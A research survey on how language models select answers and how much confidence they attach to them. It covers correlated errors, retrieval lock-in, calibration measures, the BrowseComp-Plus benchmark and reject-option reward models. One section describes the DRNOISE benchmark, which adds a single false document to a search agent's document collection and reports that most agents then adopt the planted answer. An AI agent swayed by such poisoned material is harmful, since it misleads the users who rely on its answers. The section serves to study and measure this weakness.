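In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The comparisons are not fully independent, however, because both model sizes answered the same problems.

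Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors came from a different and probably harder set of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The figure was higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. The median difference was 0.124, almost the same as the 0.133 in the full comparison.

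On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one closed about a quarter of the gap to 100% accuracy, both for reasoning models and for the others. The reasoning models gained fewer percentage points (1.1, compared with 3.5 for the others), but they also started closer to 100%.

The total loss is small because reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which a vote can go wrong. When most samples are right, the vote is almost always right too. With reasoning off, fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9% of problems, compared with 13.6% with reasoning on. On such problems, the vote was still right 14.4% of the time for the non-reasoning models and 9.8% for the reasoning ones. This difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

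Agreement was still a good signal of correctness overall in this study. Its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.94 with reasoning on and 0.87 to 0.96 with it off. These figures are much higher than the GPQA results alone would suggest, probably because most of them cover problems of very mixed difficulty, and easy problems produce both agreement and right answers.

Althoubi also tried weighting each vote by a measure of the model's confidence, which cannot help when all the votes are for the same wrong answer. Across 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, no weighting was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

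### When every sample reads the same documents

In a retrieval system, samples can also share an error because they share their source material. The probability of an answer r to a question q is an average over the sets of documents c that the retriever might return:

$$P(r \mid q) = \sum_c P(c \mid q)\,P(r \mid q, c)$$

If the retriever returns the same set c* nearly every time, the distribution being sampled is close to P(r | q, c*). Drawing more samples then tests how consistently the model reads c*, but not whether c* was the right material.

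When the repeated material is defective, Julka calls this problem retrieval-state lock-in. In absence lock-in, the retriever keeps returning nothing usable and the model answers from memory. In presence lock-in, it keeps returning coherent material about the wrong thing, as when the question about the Osireion led to Ramesses II instead of Seti I.

Presence lock-in is harder to catch. The knowledge graph did connect Ramesses II to the question, so the graph check rated the answer low-risk, and only the comparison with the retrieved text flagged it. In another case, involving the Baltic Cup, the retrieved text also supported the wrong answer, and none of the checks caught it.

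To estimate how common lock-in is, Julka counted the wrong answers on which all five samples agreed. They made up 42% of the 339 errors with graph retrieval and 59% of the 280 errors with dense retrieval, which searches by text similarity. With graph retrieval, the share was 8% on clinical questions but 55% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

These percentages are upper bounds on lock-in because other faults can also make every sample agree on a wrong answer. The model may be overconfident despite having good documents, the question may be ambiguous, or the software that compares answers may treat different ones as equivalent. Five samples can also agree by chance, since an answer the model gives 80% of the time will come up five times in a row about a third of the time. Drawing more samples would reveal disagreement in some of these cases,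 but most of the unanimous errors would probably remain. With dense retrieval on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 79% of errors showed no disagreement at five samples, and 68% showed none at 20.

A system can detect absence lock-in by recording when retrieval comes back empty. In a stress test, Julka switched off the fallback searches, and 158 of the 178 unanimous errors followed an empty result, so this check would have caught most of them. It would have been much less useful in normal operation. With graph retrieval and the fallbacks on, there were 141 unanimous errors. Julka had retrieval records for 89 of these, and none of the 89 followed an empty result.

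Julka's acceptance rule therefore requires an answer to pass three checks:

- **Samples:** the sampled answers vary no more than is typical for the dataset.
- **Retrieved text:** the passages that contradict the answer do not outnumber those that support it.
- **Graph:** the knowledge graph links the answer closely enough to the things named in the question.

The check on the text is weaker than a test for sufficient context, because passages that neither support nor contradict the answer also pass.

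The gap between 91.9% accuracy on accepted answers and 69.7% on all answers overstates how much the rule helps. The rule accepted only 86 of 1,117 answers (7.7%), and 48 of those came from the clinical questions, where about 95% of all answers were right and where Julka had tuned the graph check. If the system had picked the same number of answers from each dataset at random, about 81% would have been right. The rule improves on that, but it accepts only about one in ten of the right answers. It accepted none of the 100 answers in a yes-or-no dataset, because a knowledge graph cannot link "yes" to the question.

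### Asking a different model

The 9.6% overlap Tan and colleagues found suggests that a second model will seldom repeat the first one's errors. But Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found much more overlap between two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered questions from professional finance exams and questions about financial tables, along with altered forms of each question, such as versions with reordered options or translated text. A score from 0 to 1 measured how consistent the answers were.

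Answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 were wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 34% for those below it. But nearly 90% of all answers reached 0.8, and these included 60% of the errors. In 77.7% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because most of the consistent errors had perfect or near-perfect scores.

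Both models were consistently wrong in 159 of their 4,264 shared cases. Zhang and colleagues calculate that independent errors would have produced about 45 such cases. Some of the excess may be due to hard questions, and one question can account for several cases because it appears in several altered forms. The paper concludes that combining models does not detect these failures. That is true of errors the models share, but a second model can still reveal errors that only the first one makes.

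This overlap may have been so much larger than in the earlier study partly because the models were stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, at least roughly twice the rate expected by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models.

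Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Suppose two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both accept it as

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. In experiments with 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal states, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Shared errors rose slightly, from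 8.4% to 8.9%, with another way of reading the states. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than a less similar one.

Adding more models soon stops helping for the same reason. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLM judges from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The judges' errors were correlated (φ = 0.391), so the nine counted for only 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could count for more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of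 the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Some of the judges' errors may be defensible, because the label counted as right was the most common choice among 100 people, who often disagreed. Unanimity was still a useful sign, but a system that treated nine matching votes as nearly certain to be right would be badly overconfident.

Samples from a single model are worth even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors in rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.906 between two draws from the same model and 0.591 between draws from different models. By the formula above, 30 draws from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent estimates, compared with 1.65 for 30 draws from different models.

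A pool of models can also fail to produce the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted 2.3%, so low pairwise correlation is not enough to show that a pool will usually contain a right answer.

Even when a pool of answers contains the right one, the majority may not choose it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of the questions on a test of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

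A second model can be more useful for checking the first model's answer than for adding another vote. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) measures how improbable the words of the first model's answer are under a second model. On MMLU, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It cannot flag an error when the second model assigns the same wrong answer just as high a probability.

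Gorbett and colleagues can expose some of those shared errors without an answer key by asking two models about opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

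## Measuring recall, selection and confidence together

An evaluation can show high accuracy and good calibration without giving any information about the questions on which every candidate is wrong. Adding varied confidence scores to the earlier 100-question example shows how.

As before, the scorer picks the right answer in 63 of the 70 cases where it is listed, which leaves seven selection errors and 30 omissions. An answer now counts as confident if the system reports a confidence above 0.8.

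| | Questions | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer listed and picked | 63 | 60 | 3 |
| Right answer listed, wrong one picked | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| No right answer listed | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 19 |

Recall (70%), selection accuracy (90%) and accuracy (63%) are unchanged. Of the 81 confident answers, 60 are right, a precision of 74%. The confident-error rate under omission is 60% (18 of 30).

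If an evaluation drops the 30 omissions, 63 confident answers remain, 60 of them right, so precision rises to 95%. Someone relying on that figure would expect one in 20 confident answers to be wrong, but in use one in four would be. A scorer that corrected all three confident selection errors would raise precision over the 100 questions only to 78%.

### Which measures detect the omissions

Call this System A. System B is identical except that it is confident on 3 of the 30 omissions instead of 18. B is clearly safer, so a measure that gives both systems the same value cannot detect the problem. To work out calibration error, suppose both report 0.95 when confident and 0.43 when not.

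| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| Selection accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy when answering everything | 63% | 63% |
| Expected calibration error, omissions dropped | under 1 point | under 1 point |
| Expected calibration error, all questions | 22 points | 14 points |
| AUROC, all questions | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Answering rate with a threshold of 0.8 | 81% | 66% |
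| Accuracy of those answers | 74% | 91% |
| Unsafe confident error rate | 21% | 6% |
| Confident-error rate under omission | 60% | 10% |

The first four measures are the same for both systems. Recall and accuracy don't depend on confidence, and selection accuracy and calibration without the omissions cover only the 70 questions that have a right candidate. Calibration error over all questions differs only slightly between the systems, because B still reports a confidence of 0.43 on answers that are right only 9% of the time.

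Calibration error can also rank systems misleadingly when every question omits the right answer. In the medical test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, GPT-5's calibration error rose from 0.040 to 0.600 when the right answer was missing. GPT-4o's was lower, at 0.486, even though GPT-4o made far more confident errors.

The same study's unsafe confident error rate is the share of all questions that a system answers wrongly with high confidence. It exposes System A, but it has two weaknesses. It combines selection errors with errors under omission, so a system with 21 confident selection errors and no confident errors under omission would also score 21%, though it would need a different fix. It also depends on recall. If A's recall rose to 90% and everything else stayed in proportion, its rate would fall from 21% to about 10%, though A would be no better at noticing a missing answer.

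Measuring accuracy alongside answering rate shows how much accuracy a user gains by accepting fewer answers. Both systems are right 63% of the time when they answer every question. At a threshold of 0.8, B declines 15 questions that A answers, and A gets all 15 wrong. Plotting accuracy against answering rate for every threshold gives a fuller comparison, but the curve does not show whether the remaining errors come from the generator or the scorer.

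Only results that separate out omissions, the questions where the right answer is not among the candidates, show how confident a system is in those cases. Someone must grade every candidate, including those the system did not choose, and there must be enough omissions to be informative. With 30 omissions, an observed rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 75%. A system with 95% recall would have to answer about 600 questions to produce 30 omissions.

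*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) applies a similar split to search agents. It records how often an agent answers when its evidence is poor and how often it answers when its evidence is clear and sufficient. The paper calls the deviation from ideal behaviour "calibration error", but the measure is based on whether the agent answers, not on its stated confidence. An agent that answers from poor evidence would count as overconfident even if it said it was only 20% sure.

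### Leaving out questions with no right sample

Some researchers deliberately exclude prompts where no sample is right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, for example, compares selectors only on mixed prompts, which have both right and wrong samples. Its verifier rates a candidate by how probable the reasoning is, given the question and the candidate's answer. With 32 samples per prompt, 3,483 prompts were mixed for the number puzzle Countdown and 472 for GSM8K.

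The paper leaves out the other prompts because they would only dilute the comparison, which is a sound reason. The Countdown test set has 5,000 problems, and the model's recall with 32 samples was about 90%. If the mixed prompts all came from that set, they make up 70% of it, about another 20% had only right samples, and about 10% had only wrong ones. Over the full set, the verifier would then be right on about 88% of problems and the majority vote on about 73%. The verifier's lead would shrink from 22 points to 15, even though neither selector had changed.

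The comparison doesn't measure the verifier's score on the roughly 500 problems with only wrong samples. This matters because the paper also uses the score to decide when to stop sampling. The rule accepts the first candidate whose score passes a threshold, and with about four samples per prompt it was right on 96.2% of the mixed Countdown prompts. On a prompt with only wrong samples, the rule may accept a wrong answer, perhaps after a single draw, or it may go through all 32 samples without accepting any. Rejecting them all is safer but uses many more samples. If a tenth of prompts used all 32 samples and the rest averaged four, the overall average would be 6.8 samples per prompt.

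The GSM8K results give some reason to expect wrong answers with high scores. On the 141 prompts where right answers were in the minority, the verifier chose a right answer only 38.3% of the time. On the other 61.7%, it scored a wrong solution above every right one. The rankings don't show how high those wrong solutions scored, or whether a threshold would have rejected them.

Researchers who compare selectors on mixed prompts, which have both correct and wrong samples, have already graded every sample. Without more grading, they could also report the distribution of the winning score on prompts with only wrong samples alongside its distribution on all other prompts.

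### Fixing the document collection

It is harder to tell whether the right material was available to a search agent. OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. When an agent fails on the live web, nobody can say exactly which pages it could have found, and the web keeps changing.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus*, which replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages were enough to answer the whole question, and 830 questions passed. Each of these has, on average, 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 contain the final answer, and about 76 distracting documents found through web searches on parts of the question.

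The benchmark records each agent's accuracy, calibration error and evidence recall. Calibration error is based on the confidence the agent states in its final answer. Evidence recall is the average share of a question's evidence documents that the agent retrieved at any point in its search.

Chen, Ma and colleagues ran the same agents with two retrievers. Qwen3-Embedding-8B searches by similarity of meaning, and the weaker BM25 matches words. They do not report mean confidence, but it cannot exceed accuracy plus calibration error. It comes close to that limit if an agent is overconfident by a similar amount on most questions. The last column of the table gives the limit, and each cell shows the value for the stronger retriever first, then the value for the weaker one.

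| Agent | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Calibration error (points) | Upper limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70% → 56% | 79% → 62% | 9 → 14 | 79% → 69% |
| o3 | 63% → 49% | 73% → 57% | 17 → 13 | 80% → 62% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% → 29% | 53% → 36% | 40 → 46 | 83% → 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36% → 16% | 51% → 23% | 13 → 22 | 49% → 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% → 15% | 37% → 16% | 55 → 69 | 90% → 84% |

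If the agents were close to their limits, their confidence fell when retrieval got worse, but usually by less than their accuracy. GPT-4.1 is the most extreme case in the table: its accuracy fell by 21 points and its confidence by perhaps 7. Calibration error was higher with the weak retriever for seven of the nine agents that stated a confidence. The exceptions were o3, whose confidence may have fallen by more than its accuracy, and Qwen3-32B, which made less than one search per question. These are inferences from published averages, and confirming them would require mean confidence for right and wrong answers separately.

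Evidence recall also cannot replace the recall in the 100-question example, because an average of 50% could mean that the agent found every document for half of the questions and none for the rest, or half of the documents for every question. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) instead uses the benchmark's labels to classify individual failures. It counts a wrong answer as a failure to use the evidence only if the agent had retrieved a document sufficient to derive the right answer, not merely a relevant one.

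An agent can retrieve a document without receiving the passage it needs. The agents got only the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each document, and for 13.5% of questions the answer was beyond that point in every document that contained it. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, but its calibration error stayed at about 54 points. Its confidence therefore probably rose about as much as its accuracy, leaving it just as overconfident.

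A model may answer wrongly even when it is given a passage containing the answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* replayed a model's earlier wrong answer to a question, then supplied passages that contained the right one. The accuracy of the model Nemotron fell by 16.1 percentage points when the earlier answer was confidently worded, and by 32.9 points when the user insisted on the wrong answer.

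To separate the two kinds of failure, Chen, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and human reviewers attributed the remaining errors to its reasoning. This figure is roughly the selection accuracy at 100% recall, but it overstates it because the test also removed the distracting documents. Most of GPT-4.1's errors with the ordinary retrievers therefore occurred because it had not received the evidence it needed.

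### Whether confidence falls with the evidence

According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the original BrowseComp report found that models with browsing tools were worse calibrated than models without them. A search tool can raise accuracy as well as confidence, so an increase in average confidence could be justified. Xuan and colleagues therefore compared confidence only on questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got wrong in all three set-ups: without tools, with a search tool, and with a search tool and further training in how to use it.

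| Question set | No tools | Search tool | Search tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |

The answers in every column were wrong, so the added confidence was unwarranted. Running code had the opposite effect. On wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, confidence fell from 0.971 without tools to 0.890 with a code tool and training. The effects may differ because a failed program produces an error message, whereas a failed search still returns pages. The experiment used only one small model, whose confidence was already very high without tools.

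Larger models show a similar pattern. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked four models 783 questions about facts from before their training ended. Web search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73.1% to 86.8%, but worsened calibration across the models. But *TimeSeek* (2026) cites work in which search improved calibration on general questions, and concludes that the effect probably depends on the task.

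*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the evidence in BrowseComp-Plus harder to find by translating the evidence documents while keeping the questions and answers in English. In its cross-lingual setting, all the evidence for a question is in one of 12 languages, from Spanish to Wolof, with English as an untranslated reference. The table compares results for the original and cross-lingual collections, all with the strong retriever.

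| Agent | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Calibration error (points) | Upper limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65% → 42% | 73% → 54% | 12 → 19 | 77% → 62% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 39% → 18% | 43% → 27% | 36 → 46 | 75% → 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% → 15% | 48% → 29% | 43 → 57 | 81% → 73% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33% → 12% | 43% → 24% | 35 → 43 | 68% → 54% |

Accuracy fell by 21 to 23 points for all four agents, while the upper limit on confidence fell by 8 to 15. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was much better calibrated than the others on both collections, but its calibration error also rose. Each figure comes from a single run, though the changes were in the same direction for every agent.

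Most of the loss again came from retrieval. With all the evidence supplied directly, Qwen3.6 answered 89.2% of the cross-lingual questions correctly, compared with 93.9% of the original questions. For questions with evidence in Swahili, it was right 89.9% of the time when it received the documents and 17.4% when it had to find them. Both figures were lower for Japanese, at 73.9% and 4.3%. More searching had limited benefit. At its highest reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b made 29 searches per cross-lingual question and answered 15.2% correctly, the same share it got right on the original collection with two searches.

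To fix this overconfidence, a developer has to fit the correction to answers given at the same stage of the search as those it will adjust. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) found that retrieved evidence changes the relation between confidence and correctness, so a correction fitted to answers given without evidence becomes inaccurate once the model has searched. In some cases, such a correction lowered high confidence too far.

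### Collections with the evidence removed or contradicted

A fixed collection also lets researchers remove the evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) deleted every evidence document from BrowseComp-Plus and left the distracting ones. It gave six agents four attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. Without any tools, the agents solved 26.1% of the questions on average, so they already knew some answers. When they searched the collection without its evidence documents, they solved only 6.2% on average, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

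An accuracy figure can't distinguish an agent that declined to answer from one that gave a wrong answer with a citation. In a small test reported in *From Crawled to Published* (2025), an agent searched the public web for answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions and failed on 63 of them. It declined to answer 33 of those. For the other 30, it named a person, place or work that fitted only some of the clues, and it cited at least one source each time.

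*DRNOISE* (2026) leaves the true evidence in place and adds one false document. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to find out which supplier held a current safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records, such as certificate dates and arrival logs, lead to Brindle Components, but no single record gives the answer. The false document is a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication. The table shows averages over three runs. Its last column covers only the tasks the agent solved without the false document, and shows the share of them on which it gave the planted answer when the document was added.

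| Model | Accuracy without false document | Accuracy with it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |

Whether recall reveals this failure depends on how one defines recall. In the runs examined in detail, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record on all 100 tasks, with or without the false document, so recall by that definition was 100%. If recall means retrieving a complete chain, it fell from 45% to 16% when the false document was present, because the agent stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. This definition is also imperfect, since GPT-5.4 solved 81 of the tasks when the false document was absent, many of them without retrieving a complete chain.

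When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records directly, it solved every task without the false document and 91 of them with it. Most of the harm from the false document therefore came from ending the search early, which left the right answer out of the candidates. Some failures were selection errors, however. In one task, the agent retrieved records showing that the supplier Rook Machining had delivered late, but still named it as the supplier that was always on time.

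A general instruction to verify the answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document from 12% to 28% in single runs. An instruction that warned about summaries and told the agent to check them against individual records raised accuracy to 67%, but to write it, a developer would have to anticipate the type of false document. *DRNOISE* measures answers but not confidence, so it does not show whether a confidence threshold would have stopped any of the planted answers.

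## Trials of scorers that can reject every candidate

Any system makes fewer errors if it answers fewer questions, so a fair test of a scorer that can reject every candidate compares it with another scorer at the same answering rate. In the previous section, System A made 18 confident errors under omission and System B made 3. If A had withdrawn confident answers at random until it gave as few as B, it would still have made about 15 confident errors. B therefore not only withholds more answers than A but is also better at selecting which ones to withhold.

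At a fixed answering rate, only how a score ranks the answers matters, because a developer can always move the threshold. AUROC is therefore a better guide than calibration error, which a global correction can improve without changing the ranking.

### A reward model in which rejection scores zero

By letting the labeler reject everything on offer, Rho and Lee give the reward model the zero point that pairwise comparisons leave open. In their model, answer yᵢ to prompt x has a value R̃(x, yᵢ), and rejecting all the answers has a value C(x), which represents how demanding the labeler is about that prompt. C(x) would be higher for a factual question than for a request for a poem. The labeler adds random noise to each value and picks the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a common assumption in the economics of choice, the chance of picking yᵢ is

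$$\frac{e^{\tilde R(x,y_i)}}{e^{C(x)}+\sum_j e^{\tilde R(x,y_j)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by e^{C(x)}, and writing R for R̃ − C, gives

$$P(\text{choose } y_i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}},\qquad P(\text{reject all})=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

Rejecting everything now has a reward of zero. A positive reward means that the labeler would accept the answer more often than reject it if it were the only candidate.

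Suppose one pair of answers has rewards of 2 and 1, and another has rewards of −2 and −3. A Bradley–Terry model would treat the pairs alike, but here the labeler rejects the first pair 9% of the time and the second 84% of the time. Adding a constant to every reward would change these rejection rates, so the training data determine the constant.

The zero point is accurate only if the training data preserves how often labelers rejected every candidate. If they reject every candidate 80% of the time and a developer resamples the data to make it 50%, every learned reward rises by ln 4, or about 1.4. An answer with a true reward of −1 would then look acceptable. Rho and Lee therefore advise against rebalancing. They also note that the dataset HelpSteer2-Preference had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its creators removed those examples before training.

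The formula also assumes independent noise for each answer. Under that assumption, a labeler would reject a single answer with a reward of −2 about 88% of the time, but a list of eight such answers only 48% of the time, because each added answer is another chance for the labeler to find one good enough. If the eight were near-copies, the true rejection rate would be closer to 88%.

### Sampling until an answer is good enough

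Rho and Lee use the new reward to decide when to stop sampling:

1. Generate a batch of answers and add them to those already drawn.
2. Find the highest reward so far.
3. If it exceeds the threshold for that number of answers, return the answer and stop.
4. Otherwise, draw another batch. When the budget runs out, abstain or refer the question to a person.

A fixed threshold of zero would become easier to pass as the number of answers grew, so the cautious version of the procedure raises it. The researchers first find hard prompts by generating 150 answers to each candidate prompt. With their settings, a prompt counts as hard if at most one of the 150 scores above zero. They pool the scores from these prompts and write F(r) for the share that are no higher than r. The threshold τ for N answers then solves

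$$[F(\tau_N)]^N = F(0)$$

If 99.5% of the pooled answers score below zero, the best of 32 would exceed zero 15% of the time. The raised threshold lowers this to 0.5%, the rate for a single answer. Checking after 16 answers and again after 32 gives the system two chances to pass, which raises the rate to about 0.75%.

The reward model itself identifies the hard prompts, which is a weakness. If it overrates poor answers to a prompt, that prompt does not count as hard, and the inflated scores have no effect on the threshold.

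The experiment used a very small language model, Gemma 3 270M, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier stood in for the human labeler, and a continuation was acceptable if the classifier considered it more likely positive than not. The table compares ordinary best-of-32 sampling, with acceptance above zero, to the cautious procedure with two batches of 16. (The paper mentions 1,000 test prompts, but its counts add up to 2,000.)

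| Highest-scoring answer | Best of 32 | Two batches, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, and the system accepted it | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable, but the system accepted it | 210 | 63 |
| Unacceptable, and the system rejected it | 177 | 336 |
| Acceptable, but the system rejected it | 74 | 548 |

False acceptances fell by 70%, but the system also accepted 486 fewer good answers, more than three for every false acceptance it avoided. The answering rate dropped from 87% to 56%. If the ordinary system had withdrawn answers at random to match the lower rate, it would have had about 134 false acceptances, so roughly half of the reduction comes from answering less often. A higher threshold for best-of-32 could produce the rest, but the paper does not test this.

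The thresholds of 0.599 and 0.748 rejected good answers because they were stricter than the standard for an acceptable continuation, which was a positive-sentiment probability of only 0.5. If the reward model had learned the classifier's scale exactly, these thresholds would correspond to probabilities of 0.80 and 0.87. With the threshold kept at zero, the two-batch procedure saved 22% of the running time but made 225 false acceptances.

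### "None of the above" as a warning

A reject option can also inform a confidence score in a system that always submits an answer. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, had models write four answers to a question and then choose among them from a list that also included "None of the above". The system ignored that option when picking the answer but used its probability, p_none, to lower confidence. The simpler of their two scores is −p_none. The other starts from p_yes, the probability that the model answers yes when asked separately whether the chosen answer is a good one:

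$$s = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{none}}$$

If p_yes is 0.80 and p_none is 0.35, the score is 0.45.

The table compares how well the simpler score and the model's probability for its chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. It covers the largest and smallest models in the main results, GPT-4.1 and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3-3B.

| Questions | GPT-4.1, chosen letter | GPT-4.1, −p_none | Ministral, chosen letter | Ministral, −p_none |
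|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MedMCQA | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The probability of the chosen letter, a relative score, was hardly better than guessing. Subtracting p_none from p_yes improved the ranking by 2.5 to 4.8 points in five of six cases and worsened it by 0.7 points in the sixth.

The system never abstained, so accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, presumably because the extra option affected which answer the model preferred. The warning was not always the best signal available. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's P(True) for a single answer had a higher AUROC, 0.71, although those answers were less accurate than the ones chosen from four. Kapikiran and colleagues did not set a threshold or report how often all four answers were wrong, so the trial does not show whether p_none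 was high in those cases.

### Separate scores that add up to 300%

Scores given to each candidate separately can be inflated too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests this with six open models on MMLU, where exactly one of four options is right. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the four confidence scores totaled 198% to 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. When the prompt presented the options as a user's answers, the totals were 135% to 243%.

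These totals imply a minimum confidence in wrong options. Even if the right option always received 100%, a total of 315% would leave 215% for the three wrong ones, an average of 72% each. If the right option were missing from the list, the highest-scoring wrong option would therefore have an average confidence of at least 72%. For a total of 135%, the minimum is 12%.

Presenting the answer as the user's is an easy correction that lowered calibration error by an average of 10 to 26 percentage points across the open models and by 8 to 11 points for GPT-5.2. The totals still exceeded 100%, and confidence in right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily.

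### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

The excess total can itself be used to correct a score. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, start from the idea that a model with little knowledge of a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains. Their method, DINCO, has the model generate rival answers, asks for its confidence in each one separately, and divides its confidence in the original answer by the total:

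$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0)+\sum_{c} f(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}$$

Here f is the model's confidence, c₀ is its answer and each c is a rival. The weights come from a small language model that judges whether one claim implies or contradicts another. The weight w_unique reduces the influence of rivals that repeat each other, and w_contra reduces the influence of rivals compatible with c₀. The final DINCO score averages this figure with the share of sampled answers that agree with c₀.

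The table gives three examples in which every rival has full weight.

| Confidence in the answer | Confidence in three rivals | Total | Normalised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the maximum in the formula stops the method from raising a low score. Ordinary normalisation would have doubled 0.20 to 0.40, hiding that every candidate on the list had scored low.

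DINCO depends on a list of answers that the model generated, so the truth may be missing from it. DINCO can still correct for this omission when the model is ignorant, because a rival answer only has to be plausible to lower the score. In the first row, confidence falls to 0.30 even if all four answers are wrong, because the model accepts several incompatible claims. But if the answer in the second row is a firm misconception and the truth is not among the rivals, its score stays at 0.90, because the model finds all the rivals implausible. If the list had included the truth with a confidence of 0.80, the score would have fallen to 0.50.

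The agreement half of the score makes this weakness worse. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the final score is at least 0.50, and in the second row it would be 0.95.

Normalisation can also lower confidence in right answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin examined the total confidence in ten answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The total was higher on average when the model's answer was wrong, which supports their explanation, but it was also above 1 for many questions the model answered correctly.

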